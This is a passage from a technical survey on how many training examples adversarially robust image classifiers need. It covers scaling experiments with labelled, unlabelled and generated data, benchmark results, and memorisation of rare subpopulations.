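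That cannot be true of every class if the learner must be proper. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) adapts the 2019 construction to any ρ below 1. All the classifiers are wrong on the same region, which fills exactly a share ρ of each perturbation set, the maximum allowed. Each classifier is also wrong on small regions of its own near its picked inputs. However small these regions are, they push its errors there above ρ, so a proper learner again has to guess which inputs matter.

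The difficulty comes from the penalty's sudden jump at ρ. Raman and colleagues show that if the penalty instead grows gradually with the share of allowed versions that the classifier gets wrong, simply minimising it over the training set learns every class of finite VC dimension, with nearly as few examples as clean learning needs.

Robustness to 99% of changes, rather than all of them, is useful against accidental noise, but it doesn't protect against a deliberate attack, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%.

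## What labelled, unlabelled and generated data achieve in practice

Researchers train neural networks on datasets of different sizes and measure the growth in robust accuracy, because the worst-case theorems do not predict how many photographs a network needs to become robust.

### Training on part of a dataset

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks to resist ℓ∞ attacks of several sizes, using nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result for each subset, to measure the effect of the data rather than of a particular network. On all three datasets, a given level of robust accuracy took significantly more images than the same level of clean accuracy. The pattern is clearest on SVHN, which has enough images for the accuracy curves to flatten. Clean accuracy on SVHN reached its maximum with far fewer images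 than robust accuracy did.

Prach and Lampert measured certified robust accuracy in a similar experiment. They held computation fixed, so a network trained on half the images passed through them twice as often. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Together, the results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 form an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat where the network has too few images to do much better than guessing, then rises by a constant amount per doubling, and flattens again as it nears 100%.

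Training longer on the same images also helped, but much less, and each doubling of training time brought a smaller gain than the last. Architecture hardly mattered. After long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one had very similar certified accuracy, although convolution greatly improves clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues had hoped that building knowledge of images into a network would reduce the data it needs, but convolution, at least, does not seem to do this.

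Prach and Lampert do not know why each doubling gives the same gain, but they offer a possible explanation. If a model's prediction for a test image depends on only a few training images, such as the most similar ones, then the chance that the nth training image is among them is roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances from n₁ to n₂ images is roughly proportional to ln(n₂/n₁), which is the same for every doubling.

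If each doubling of the training data added five points, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 90% would take 2.4 million images. The real number is probably much larger, because the curve flattens. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite was trained on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images and reached 78.1%, whereas a constant five points per doubling would have given about 84%.

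### Why labels are not the bottleneck

Labelling images is expensive, so it matters whether the extra images need labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, start from a simple bound. A classifier can fail under attack only if it is wrong on the unaltered input or if its answer changes somewhere in the perturbation set:

$$\text{robust error}(f) \;\le\; \text{clean error}(f) + \Pr\,[\,\text{there is an } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq f(x)\,].$$

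The second term does not contain the label y, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled images. It is also the larger term in practice. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of about 13% and a robust error of about 54%, so unstable answers accounted for at least 41 percentage points.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues the extra examples need no labels at all. Their method is self-training, which has three steps:

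1. Average yᵢxᵢ over a few labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use this classifier to guess a label ỹⱼ for each of m unlabelled inputs xⱼ.
3. Average ỹⱼxⱼ over the m inputs to get the final weights ŵ.

Write eⱼ for the noise in input j, so that xⱼ = yⱼθ + eⱼ. The final weights are therefore

$$\hat w = \gamma\,\theta + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j e_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j y_j .$$

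The product ỹⱼyⱼ is +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, so γ equals one minus twice the share of wrong guesses. Wrong guesses shrink the signal but don't turn it in a new direction. The second term is noise with a standard deviation of about σ/√m per coordinate, just as with true labels, because multiplying symmetric noise by +1 or −1 does not change its size. (The guesses do depend on the noise along the one direction that the first classifier uses. The noise in the other d − 1 perpendicular directions is independent of them, so this makes little difference in high dimension.)

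Dividing ŵ by γ doesn't change the classifier's predictions, and it gives θ plus noise of size σ/(γ√m). The average of n correctly labelled examples has noise of size σ/√n, so m inputs with guessed labels are as useful as about γ²m labelled ones. If the first classifier is wrong a third of the time, γ is 1/3 and it takes nine unlabelled inputs to replace one labelled example. If it is wrong 10% of the time, γ is 0.8 and it takes about 1.6 unlabelled inputs.

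Carmon and colleagues proved that once there are enough labels for a clean error of one third, self-training brings the robust error down to 0.1%, and the number of unlabelled inputs it needs is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples needed without it. The constant in their bound is 72 times larger than the one for labelled data, mostly because the proof assumes only that γ is at least 1/6. The number of extra inputs actually needed can be close to zero. In the earlier example with 100 million coordinates, a single labelled example is enough to guess the other labels almost perfectly, so one labelled and 40 unlabelled inputs do as well as 40 labelled ones.

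Unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of inputs. The same is true of Prach and Lampert's hypercube task, where a learner could use the tiny coordinate to label any number of inputs but would still need exponentially many of them to become robust.

Carmon and colleagues also considered unlabelled data in which only a share α of the inputs comes from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. The irrelevant inputs add noise to the average but no signal, so the signal falls to αγθ and the learner needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half of the inputs are irrelevant, it needs four times as many.

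### Experiments with unlabelled photographs

To compare labelled with unlabelled images directly, both groups took labelled datasets and removed some of the labels. They trained a network on the images that still had labels, used it to predict the missing labels, and then adversarially trained a new network on all the images.

| Experiment | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With the same images added and their true labels |
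|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN: 1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN: 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

(The ℓ∞ attacks had sizes of 8/255, 0.01 and 4/255 respectively, so only figures within a row are comparable.)

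Uesato and colleagues report that unlabelled images brought a gain of 21.7 points on CIFAR-10, over 95% of the gain from true labels. The accuracies in the table imply about 94%. In all three experiments, adding images without their true labels brought more than 90% of the benefit of adding them with those labels.

Uesato and colleagues then tested how accurate the guesses need to be. They trained the guessing network on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates ranging from 48% down to 7%. The robust accuracy of the final network hardly changed as long as no more than 23% of the guesses were wrong. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. Clean accuracy was much more sensitive to wrong guesses. In ordinary networks trained on guessed labels, it fell by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of wrong guesses. This difference fits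 the bound above, since training on an image with the wrong label can still help a network keep its answer stable.

Carmon and colleagues next took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with those ten classes and an eleventh for everything else, and used it to select 500,000 images. They then trained the final network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how much the network's output probabilities change under attack.

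The extra images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. RobustBench lists the same model's robust accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack as 59.53%. Clean and robust accuracy both rose by several points, which would be surprising if they conflicted on photographs as sharply as in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. A shortage of data explains this result better.

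More data did not improve robustness without robust training. When Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same 550,000 images, it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Two popular methods of data augmentation, which alter existing images by blanking out patches or applying automatically chosen transformations, improved clean accuracy but gave essentially no gain in robustness. With the 500,000 unlabelled images, 8,000 labels were enough to exceed the robust accuracy of a network trained on the 50,000 labelled images alone.

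The choice of images matters a good deal. Uesato and colleagues searched the same collection for images whose search terms matched the CIFAR-10 classes, and kept those that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was most confident about. With one network architecture, the results under their strongest attack were as follows:

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
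| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

Training with the largest set produced a worse network than training with no extra images. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the set's many images that do not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues added just as many images and gained seven points. Their eleventh class may have filtered out more of the irrelevant images, but the two training methods also differed.

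Network size also limited robust accuracy. With the added images, the network of Uesato and colleagues no longer fitted its training set well under attack. With 200,000 extra images, making the network about three times as deep raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%.

### Generated images

Suitable photographs are hard to find in large numbers, so researchers began generating images. A copy of the RobustBench ranking on Nicholas Carlini's website lists a small network by Gowal and colleagues (2021) that used 100 million generated images and reached 58.50% robust accuracy, about as much as the model of Carmon and colleagues. Wang and colleagues (2023) used images from a better diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Their best network reached 70.69%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment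 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

The success of generated images is surprising because the generator usually learns from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so its output contains no new observations. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound applies to every learning method, including one that fits a generator and then trains on its output, so generated data could not get around it. The success on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the 50,000 real images already contained enough information for robust accuracy well above the 47% reached in 2018, and that ordinary adversarial training failed to use it. This argument is not conclusive, because researchers judge generators partly with a network trained on other photographs, which may introduce some outside knowledge. But it does weaken the original conjecture that CIFAR-10 was too small.

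Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the number of generated images, their quality and the size of the network. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million images, showing almost every image only once. To measure quality they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. One of the formulas they fitted for the loss under attack is, slightly rewritten,

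$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last remains however large both become, and better images reduce it only as far as E.

The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. The two should grow at roughly the same rate if the images are good, but if the images are very poor, most of the additional computation should go into a larger network, because more images of that kind add little. According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on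 more images, and reached 71.59%.

Their best model trained on 300 million different generated images, mixed with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training used 500 million samples in total, and the model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Another network, trained without real images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

These gains are small for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million images, about nine doublings of the 550,000 used by Carmon and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose by 14 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling, and part of that must be due to larger networks and better training methods. Prach and Lampert's figure of five points per doubling comes from much smaller datasets and a weaker attack.

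Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. They estimate that getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, and a small error in a fitted exponent could move the plateau considerably. It is more certain that gaining another ten or fifteen points by scaling up the methods of 2024 would take an impractical amount of computation.

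### Attacked images that also mislead people

To find out why there might be a plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which their best model failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered images and then the originals, and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered ones. On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have recognised all of the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

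Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised it, or if one rater did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

Apparently, then, a change of 8/255 can alter the true label of some of these tiny images. This is compatible with the large distances that other researchers measured between photographs of different classes, because an attack on a picture of a horse only has to produce a picture that people would no longer call a horse, not one that matches a real photograph of a deer.

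However, nearly three quarters of the model's failures were on images that remained recognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The study is also small, and its raters knew its purpose. The attack targeted the network, so an attack designed against people might have lowered their accuracy further. 90% is not a mathematical limit, because the benchmark scores answers against the original label, which a classifier with enough knowledge of the original photographs could sometimes recover where a person could not. The agreement between the human score and the predicted plateau is suggestive but may well be a coincidence.

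### The best results in late 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, less than two points above the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It uses the same architecture as that network and has almost the same clean accuracy, 93.6%. All 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison for this attack date from 2018 to 2024. Progress on the benchmark has evidently slowed, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the difficulty of the problem and how much to researchers turning to other tasks.

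Bunzel compares 186 robust models on four benchmarks with the best ordinary models:

| Benchmark and attack size | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Their mean robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
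| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and its mean robust accuracy is 21 points lower. This gap is consistent with robustness requiring many examples of each class, but telling a hundred classes apart is also harder than telling ten apart.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that seven of the 24 models ranked highest for robustness on ImageNet in February 2025 were versions of two network families, ConvNeXt and Swin. The ten most robust ImageNet models have a mean clean accuracy of 77.94%, about 13 points below the best ordinary model.

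Some of this loss in clean accuracy comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ attack with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture, the mean difference fell from 12 to 7.6 points. The ten most robust of these models have an above-average mean clean accuracy of 93.65%. So the models that resist attacks best also tend to lose the least clean accuracy, which again suggests that poor training and too little data caused much of the apparent conflict between robustness and clean accuracy.

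### When more data widens the gap or does harm

In some theoretical models, more data can also make a robust classifier worse, at least by some measures. Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that additional data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. According to Prach and Lampert, Min and colleagues (2021) showed that on Gaussian data the test loss of a robust linear classifier can rise with more data, or can fall, rise and fall again.

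A calculation in the Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Every coordinate of the centre θ is +1 or −1, the noise is σ = 10, and the learner chooses weights between −1 and 1. It minimises the average of −y⟨w, x⟩ over the training set after an adversary changes each coordinate by up to ε. The solution is to average yᵢxᵢ over the training examples, then give weight +1 or −1 to each coordinate whose average exceeds ε in size and weight 0 to the rest. The table shows the clean signal, which is the expected value of y⟨w, x⟩/d on new, unaltered inputs. It is 1 when every weight is right and 0 when the classifier has learned nothing.

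| Training examples | Ordinary classifier (ε = 0) | Robust classifier, ε = 0.8 | Robust classifier, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.8, the robust classifier improves steadily as training examples are added, but at first more slowly than the ordinary one. The gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.30 and then closes again. At ε = 1.2, the robust classifier gets worse once the training set passes a certain size. An adversary this strong can cancel the whole difference between the classes, so the best defence is to ignore every coordinate. With few examples, noise makes many coordinates look strong enough to use, and the classifier keeps many useful weights by accident. More examples reduce the noise, and training then discards every coordinate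 as too weak.

The calculation shows that more data does not always help, but it has little bearing on photographs. In the calculation, more data does harm when the attack is larger than the signal, whereas people can still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images. The table also gives the size of the signal, not the number of mistakes. With 100 million coordinates, a signal of 0.02 would still be enough for almost perfect clean accuracy.

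### Model size and curation

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4 point lower rate.

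Larger models usually have larger training sets, so each of these two figures includes some of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times more parameters was still 12.5 points. On this estimate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the success rate by only about two points.

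Zimmerli and colleagues also argue that careful selection of images matters more than their number. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million curated images without labels. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to this rate but did not match it. Many CLIP models, which learned from images and captions collected from the web, did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest. But these families differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation. Among CLIP models of the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

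These results concern a different kind of robustness from the CIFAR-10 experiments. The attacks were black-box, meaning they did not use the model's parameters or gradients, and they had no limit on the size of the change. They included random shifts of colour and brightness, overlaid geometric patterns, common image defects such as blur, and artistic renderings of the same objects. Most did not search for the worst change to a particular image. A model can do well on such tests and still have no robust accuracy against small worst-case changes. The ordinary network of Carmon and colleagues had none after training on 550,000 images. The study is good evidence that more data alone does little for robustness to large visible changes, but it does not show how much data adversarial training needs.

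## The argument that rare examples will be the least robust

If robustness takes more examples than clean accuracy, it should be lowest where examples are scarcest. A training set may contain thousands of pictures of common birds and a single picture of an ostrich. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, treat the subpopulation that such a rare picture comes from as a separate classification task with one or a few training examples. They infer from Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robustness must be extremely hard to generalise for these subpopulations.

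This inference follows from the theorem only if real datasets contain many such small groups and training on the larger groups does not make a classifier robust on the small ones. Research on memorisation provides evidence for the first condition.

### Why accurate learners memorise single examples

Neural networks usually fit almost every label in their training set, including those of outliers and mislabelled images. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why this can improve clean accuracy. In Feldman's long-tail theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Most subpopulations are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all inputs.

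In the simplest version, all members of a subpopulation have the same label, and the learner may be unable to guess it without seeing an example. The learner also doesn't know how frequent each subpopulation is. Suppose one of them appears exactly once among n training examples. If its frequency is around 1/n, new members will turn up and the label is worth memorising, but if its frequency is far lower, the label is useless. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so its best strategy is to memorise the label in either case.

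Feldman proved that any learner that fails to do so pays for it in clean error:

$$\text{excess clean error} \;\ge\; \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples misclassified}, \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]} .$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and the excess is relative to the best possible learner. The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once.

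Feldman works this out for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the kth most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/k (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training examples are the only example from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong. Its excess error is therefore about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations missing from the training set.

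Not memorising adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n. Memorisation can also do harm. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues point out in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2025) that a network may learn a misleading pattern that fits most of the data and then memorise the exceptions. Its training loss then falls to zero, which leaves no training signal for learning a better pattern.

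Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so Feldman adds an assumption called coupling, which requires a classifier's answer on a training example to be a good predictor of its answers on other members of the same subpopulation. Coupling applies only to unaltered inputs, so a classifier could satisfy it perfectly and still change its answer on every one of those inputs when an attacker alters them slightly.

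### Measuring memorisation and influence

Feldman defines the memorisation value of training example i as the fall in the chance of classifying it correctly when it is removed from the training set S:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } S}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } S \text{ without } i}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 0 means that the network learns the right answer from the rest of the data, and a value near 1 means that it gets the example right only because it trained on it. The memorisation value, averaged over examples and random training sets, equals the expected generalisation gap in clean error, apart from a negligible difference of one training example. The influence value of training example i on a test example j is defined the same way, with (xⱼ, yⱼ) in place of (xᵢ, yᵢ) inside the probabilities.

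Computing these values directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate for every image from the same 4,000 networks. They did the same with 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

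On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% had a value of at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random images.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image (0.25 or more) had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class:

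| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the training and test images look alike. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the 888 influenced test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. These training images seem to help almost only with test images that resemble them, as the long-tail theory predicts.

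### The inference, premise by premise

The argument that rare examples will be the least robust has three premises:

1. Many subpopulations have only a few training examples, and together they make up a considerable share of inputs.
2. Within a subpopulation, robust accuracy takes many more examples than clean accuracy.
3. Training on common subpopulations does little to make a classifier robust on rare ones.

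If all three hold, a classifier will be accurate on many rare subpopulations without being robust on them.

A subpopulation that the classifier often gets wrong without any attack would have low robust accuracy even if the argument were wrong, because robust error is never lower than clean error. The argument makes the stronger prediction that the difference between clean and robust accuracy will be large on subpopulations with a few training examples.

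A network can learn to classify rare training examples correctly under attack without becoming more robust on new inputs. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves this for a simplified network trained on data in which a few examples lack any learnable feature. In this setting, adversarial training memorises the noise in at least one such example, and robust error is then close to zero on the training set but at least about one half on new inputs. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) assumes that a memorised feature protects the training image but not unseen images of the same difficult kind.

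### An illustration with 50,000 subpopulations

A calculation can illustrate how large the effect could be, though it doesn't estimate the effect for any real dataset. As in Feldman's example, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the kth most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Suppose a classifier is accurate on a subpopulation if the training set is expected to contain at least one example of it, and robust if the expected number is at least 40, which is how many examples averaging needs in the Gaussian example with 100 million coordinates. Assume also that examples from one subpopulation don't help the classifier on any other.

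The frequencies must add up to one, so the kth subpopulation has frequency 1/(11.4k), where 11.4 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000. Its expected number of training examples is about 4,387/k. This is at least one for the 4,387 most common subpopulations and at least 40 for the 109 most common. The K most common subpopulations together make up a share

$$\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K}{11.4} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln K + 0.58}{11.4}$$

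of all inputs. For K = 4,387 this is 79%, and for K = 109 it is 46%. About a third of all inputs therefore belong to subpopulations on which the classifier is accurate but not robust.

Doubling the training set doubles K, as long as some subpopulations remain below the threshold. This adds (ln 2)/11.4, or about 6 percentage points. The table also shows the result if robustness takes only 11 examples, as it does for the best possible learner in the Gaussian example.

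| Training examples | Accurate (1 expected example) | Robust, if it takes 11 | Robust, if it takes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 64% | 52% |
| 500,000 | 99% | 78% | 66% |
| 5,000,000 | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Robust coverage falls only with the logarithm of the number of examples needed for robustness, so that number matters less than it might seem to. If robustness took five examples instead of 40, the difference between accurate and robust coverage at 50,000 training examples would shrink from 32 points to 14.

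The shape of the tail matters much more. If frequencies fell as 1/k² instead of 1/k, subpopulations with at least one example would account for 99.7% of inputs, and those with at least 40 would account for 97.8%. Almost all inputs would then come from a few dozen well-represented subpopulations, and the problem would hardly exist.

The sharp threshold at an expected count is a simplification, since actual counts vary by chance. If the classifier is accurate on every subpopulation with at least one actual training example, coverage is 83%, which agrees with Feldman's figure of 17% for unseen subpopulations. If it needs 40 actual examples, coverage is still 46%.

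Prach and Lampert also measured a constant gain on CIFAR-10, of about five points of certified accuracy per doubling. A long tail could explain this pattern, but the similar size of the two gains is little evidence for it, because the calculated gain depends on the assumptions about the tail. With a million subpopulations, for example, it would be 4.8 points per doubling.

### Whether so many subpopulations are rare

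Feldman and Zhang's estimates are good evidence that some image datasets have a long tail. In the illustration, about 8% of new inputs come from a subpopulation with exactly one training example. Feldman and Zhang found that 774 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, or 7.7%, were each strongly influenced by a single training image. The close match is partly luck, since the count depends on their threshold of 0.15 and the prediction depends on the assumed number of subpopulations. But it suggests that the illustration doesn't greatly exaggerate the tail for CIFAR-100. The share was only 2.6% on ImageNet and 0.3% on MNIST.

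Feldman and Zhang found that images with memorisation values near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so a high value does not always indicate a rare but valid example. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for treating atypical examples and noise alike. The distinction matters here because a mislabelled image has no subpopulation on which its label could help. High influence on a test image is better evidence, but imperfect. Pairs of training and test images with influence above 0.4, which were less than a fifth of those found, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

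The subpopulations are also hard to identify. Feldman notes that they need not match categories people would recognise, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. A network with better features might treat two small groups as one larger group. Still, when Feldman and Zhang compared four network architectures on CIFAR-100, the sets of images they memorised overlapped strongly.

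### How many examples a subpopulation needs

The figure of 40 comes from one case with Gaussian noise, and other distributions give very different numbers. If a subpopulation is compact and far from all others, a single training example is enough for robustness as well as accuracy. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule withstands attacks of size r if any two members of the subpopulation are at most D apart and every input from another subpopulation is more than D + 2r away. The reason is the same as in Prach and Lampert's guarantee.

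Images of the same kind of object are not compact in this sense when compared by their pixel values. Prach and Lampert show this with their estimates of how many images a nearest-neighbour rule would need on CIFAR-10. The images might be compact in a representation that a network has learned, but that would help only if attacks could not change the representation much.

A classifier that has to memorise irrelevant details is not necessarily fragile. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) study a task in which each subpopulation fixes the values of some randomly chosen bits and leaves the others random. A learner with only one example from a subpopulation can't tell which bits are fixed. They prove that if many subpopulations appear only once, any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store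 a constant fraction of the information in the training set, even though most of it may be irrelevant.

Such irrelevant details help an adversary a lot in the Gaussian model but only a little in this task. Suppose two subpopulations of 10,000-bit inputs each have a tenth of their bits fixed, and the learner stores one example of each. A new input agrees with the stored example from its own subpopulation on about 5,500 bits and with the other on about 5,000. The adversary has to flip about 250 bits to make the two counts equal, since one well-chosen flip lowers the first and raises the second. If the learner knew which bits were fixed, the adversary would need roughly 450 flips. One example per subpopulation therefore provides more than half of the achievable robustness.

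The Gaussian lower bound also depends on what the learner must distinguish. Suppose the learner in the example with 100 million coordinates is given the exact centre μ of a common subpopulation, but no examples of a rare one with the opposite label. The two centres are independent random vectors of ±1. The inner product ⟨x, μ⟩ is then about 100 million for common inputs and typically within a million of zero for rare ones. An adversary with ε = 0.25 can change it by at most 25 million, so the learner can robustly classify inputs as rare when their inner product is below 50 million.

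Exclusion fails when two rare subpopulations have different labels, because knowing the common ones doesn't help the learner tell the rare ones apart. With one example of each, the learner's estimates of the two centres are so uncertain that an adversary can shift both to their midpoint. Schmidt and colleagues' argument then applies again. So the premise that robustness takes many examples is most plausible for rare subpopulations that a classifier must distinguish from other rare ones, if their examples are as noisy as in the Gaussian model.

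### What carries over from common subpopulations

The Gaussian lower bound assumes that the learner has no prior information about a subpopulation's centre. But a network trained on thousands of pictures of ordinary birds has already learned about feathers, beaks and lighting before it uses its one picture of an ostrich.

Even partial knowledge of this kind can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose that the common subpopulations have taught the learner that all centres lie in a certain k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. After averaging the n examples of a rare subpopulation, the learner can project the result onto this subspace, which removes the noise in all other directions. The earlier condition for averaging to withstand an attack then becomes

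$$n > \frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

With d = 100 million, σ = 30 and ε = 0.25, this cruder condition requires 60 examples without the subspace. If k is 10 million, it requires six, and if k is 1,000, a single example is more than enough.

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. A learner first uses adversarial training on many source tasks to find a shared representation, which turns each input into k numbers. It then fits a simple predictor on this representation for a new task with m examples. The bound on excess robust loss has one part that depends on the source data and another of order √(kC/m), up to logarithms, where C measures the complexity of the simple predictor. The new task's examples therefore only have to determine the predictor, because the representation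 is learned from the source tasks.

The theorem requires the source tasks to be diverse and suitably related to the new one. It also assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in their labels. A rare subpopulation does not fit this assumption because its inputs are unusual. The result shows how sharing could work but does not guarantee that a representation learned from common birds is robust on ostriches.

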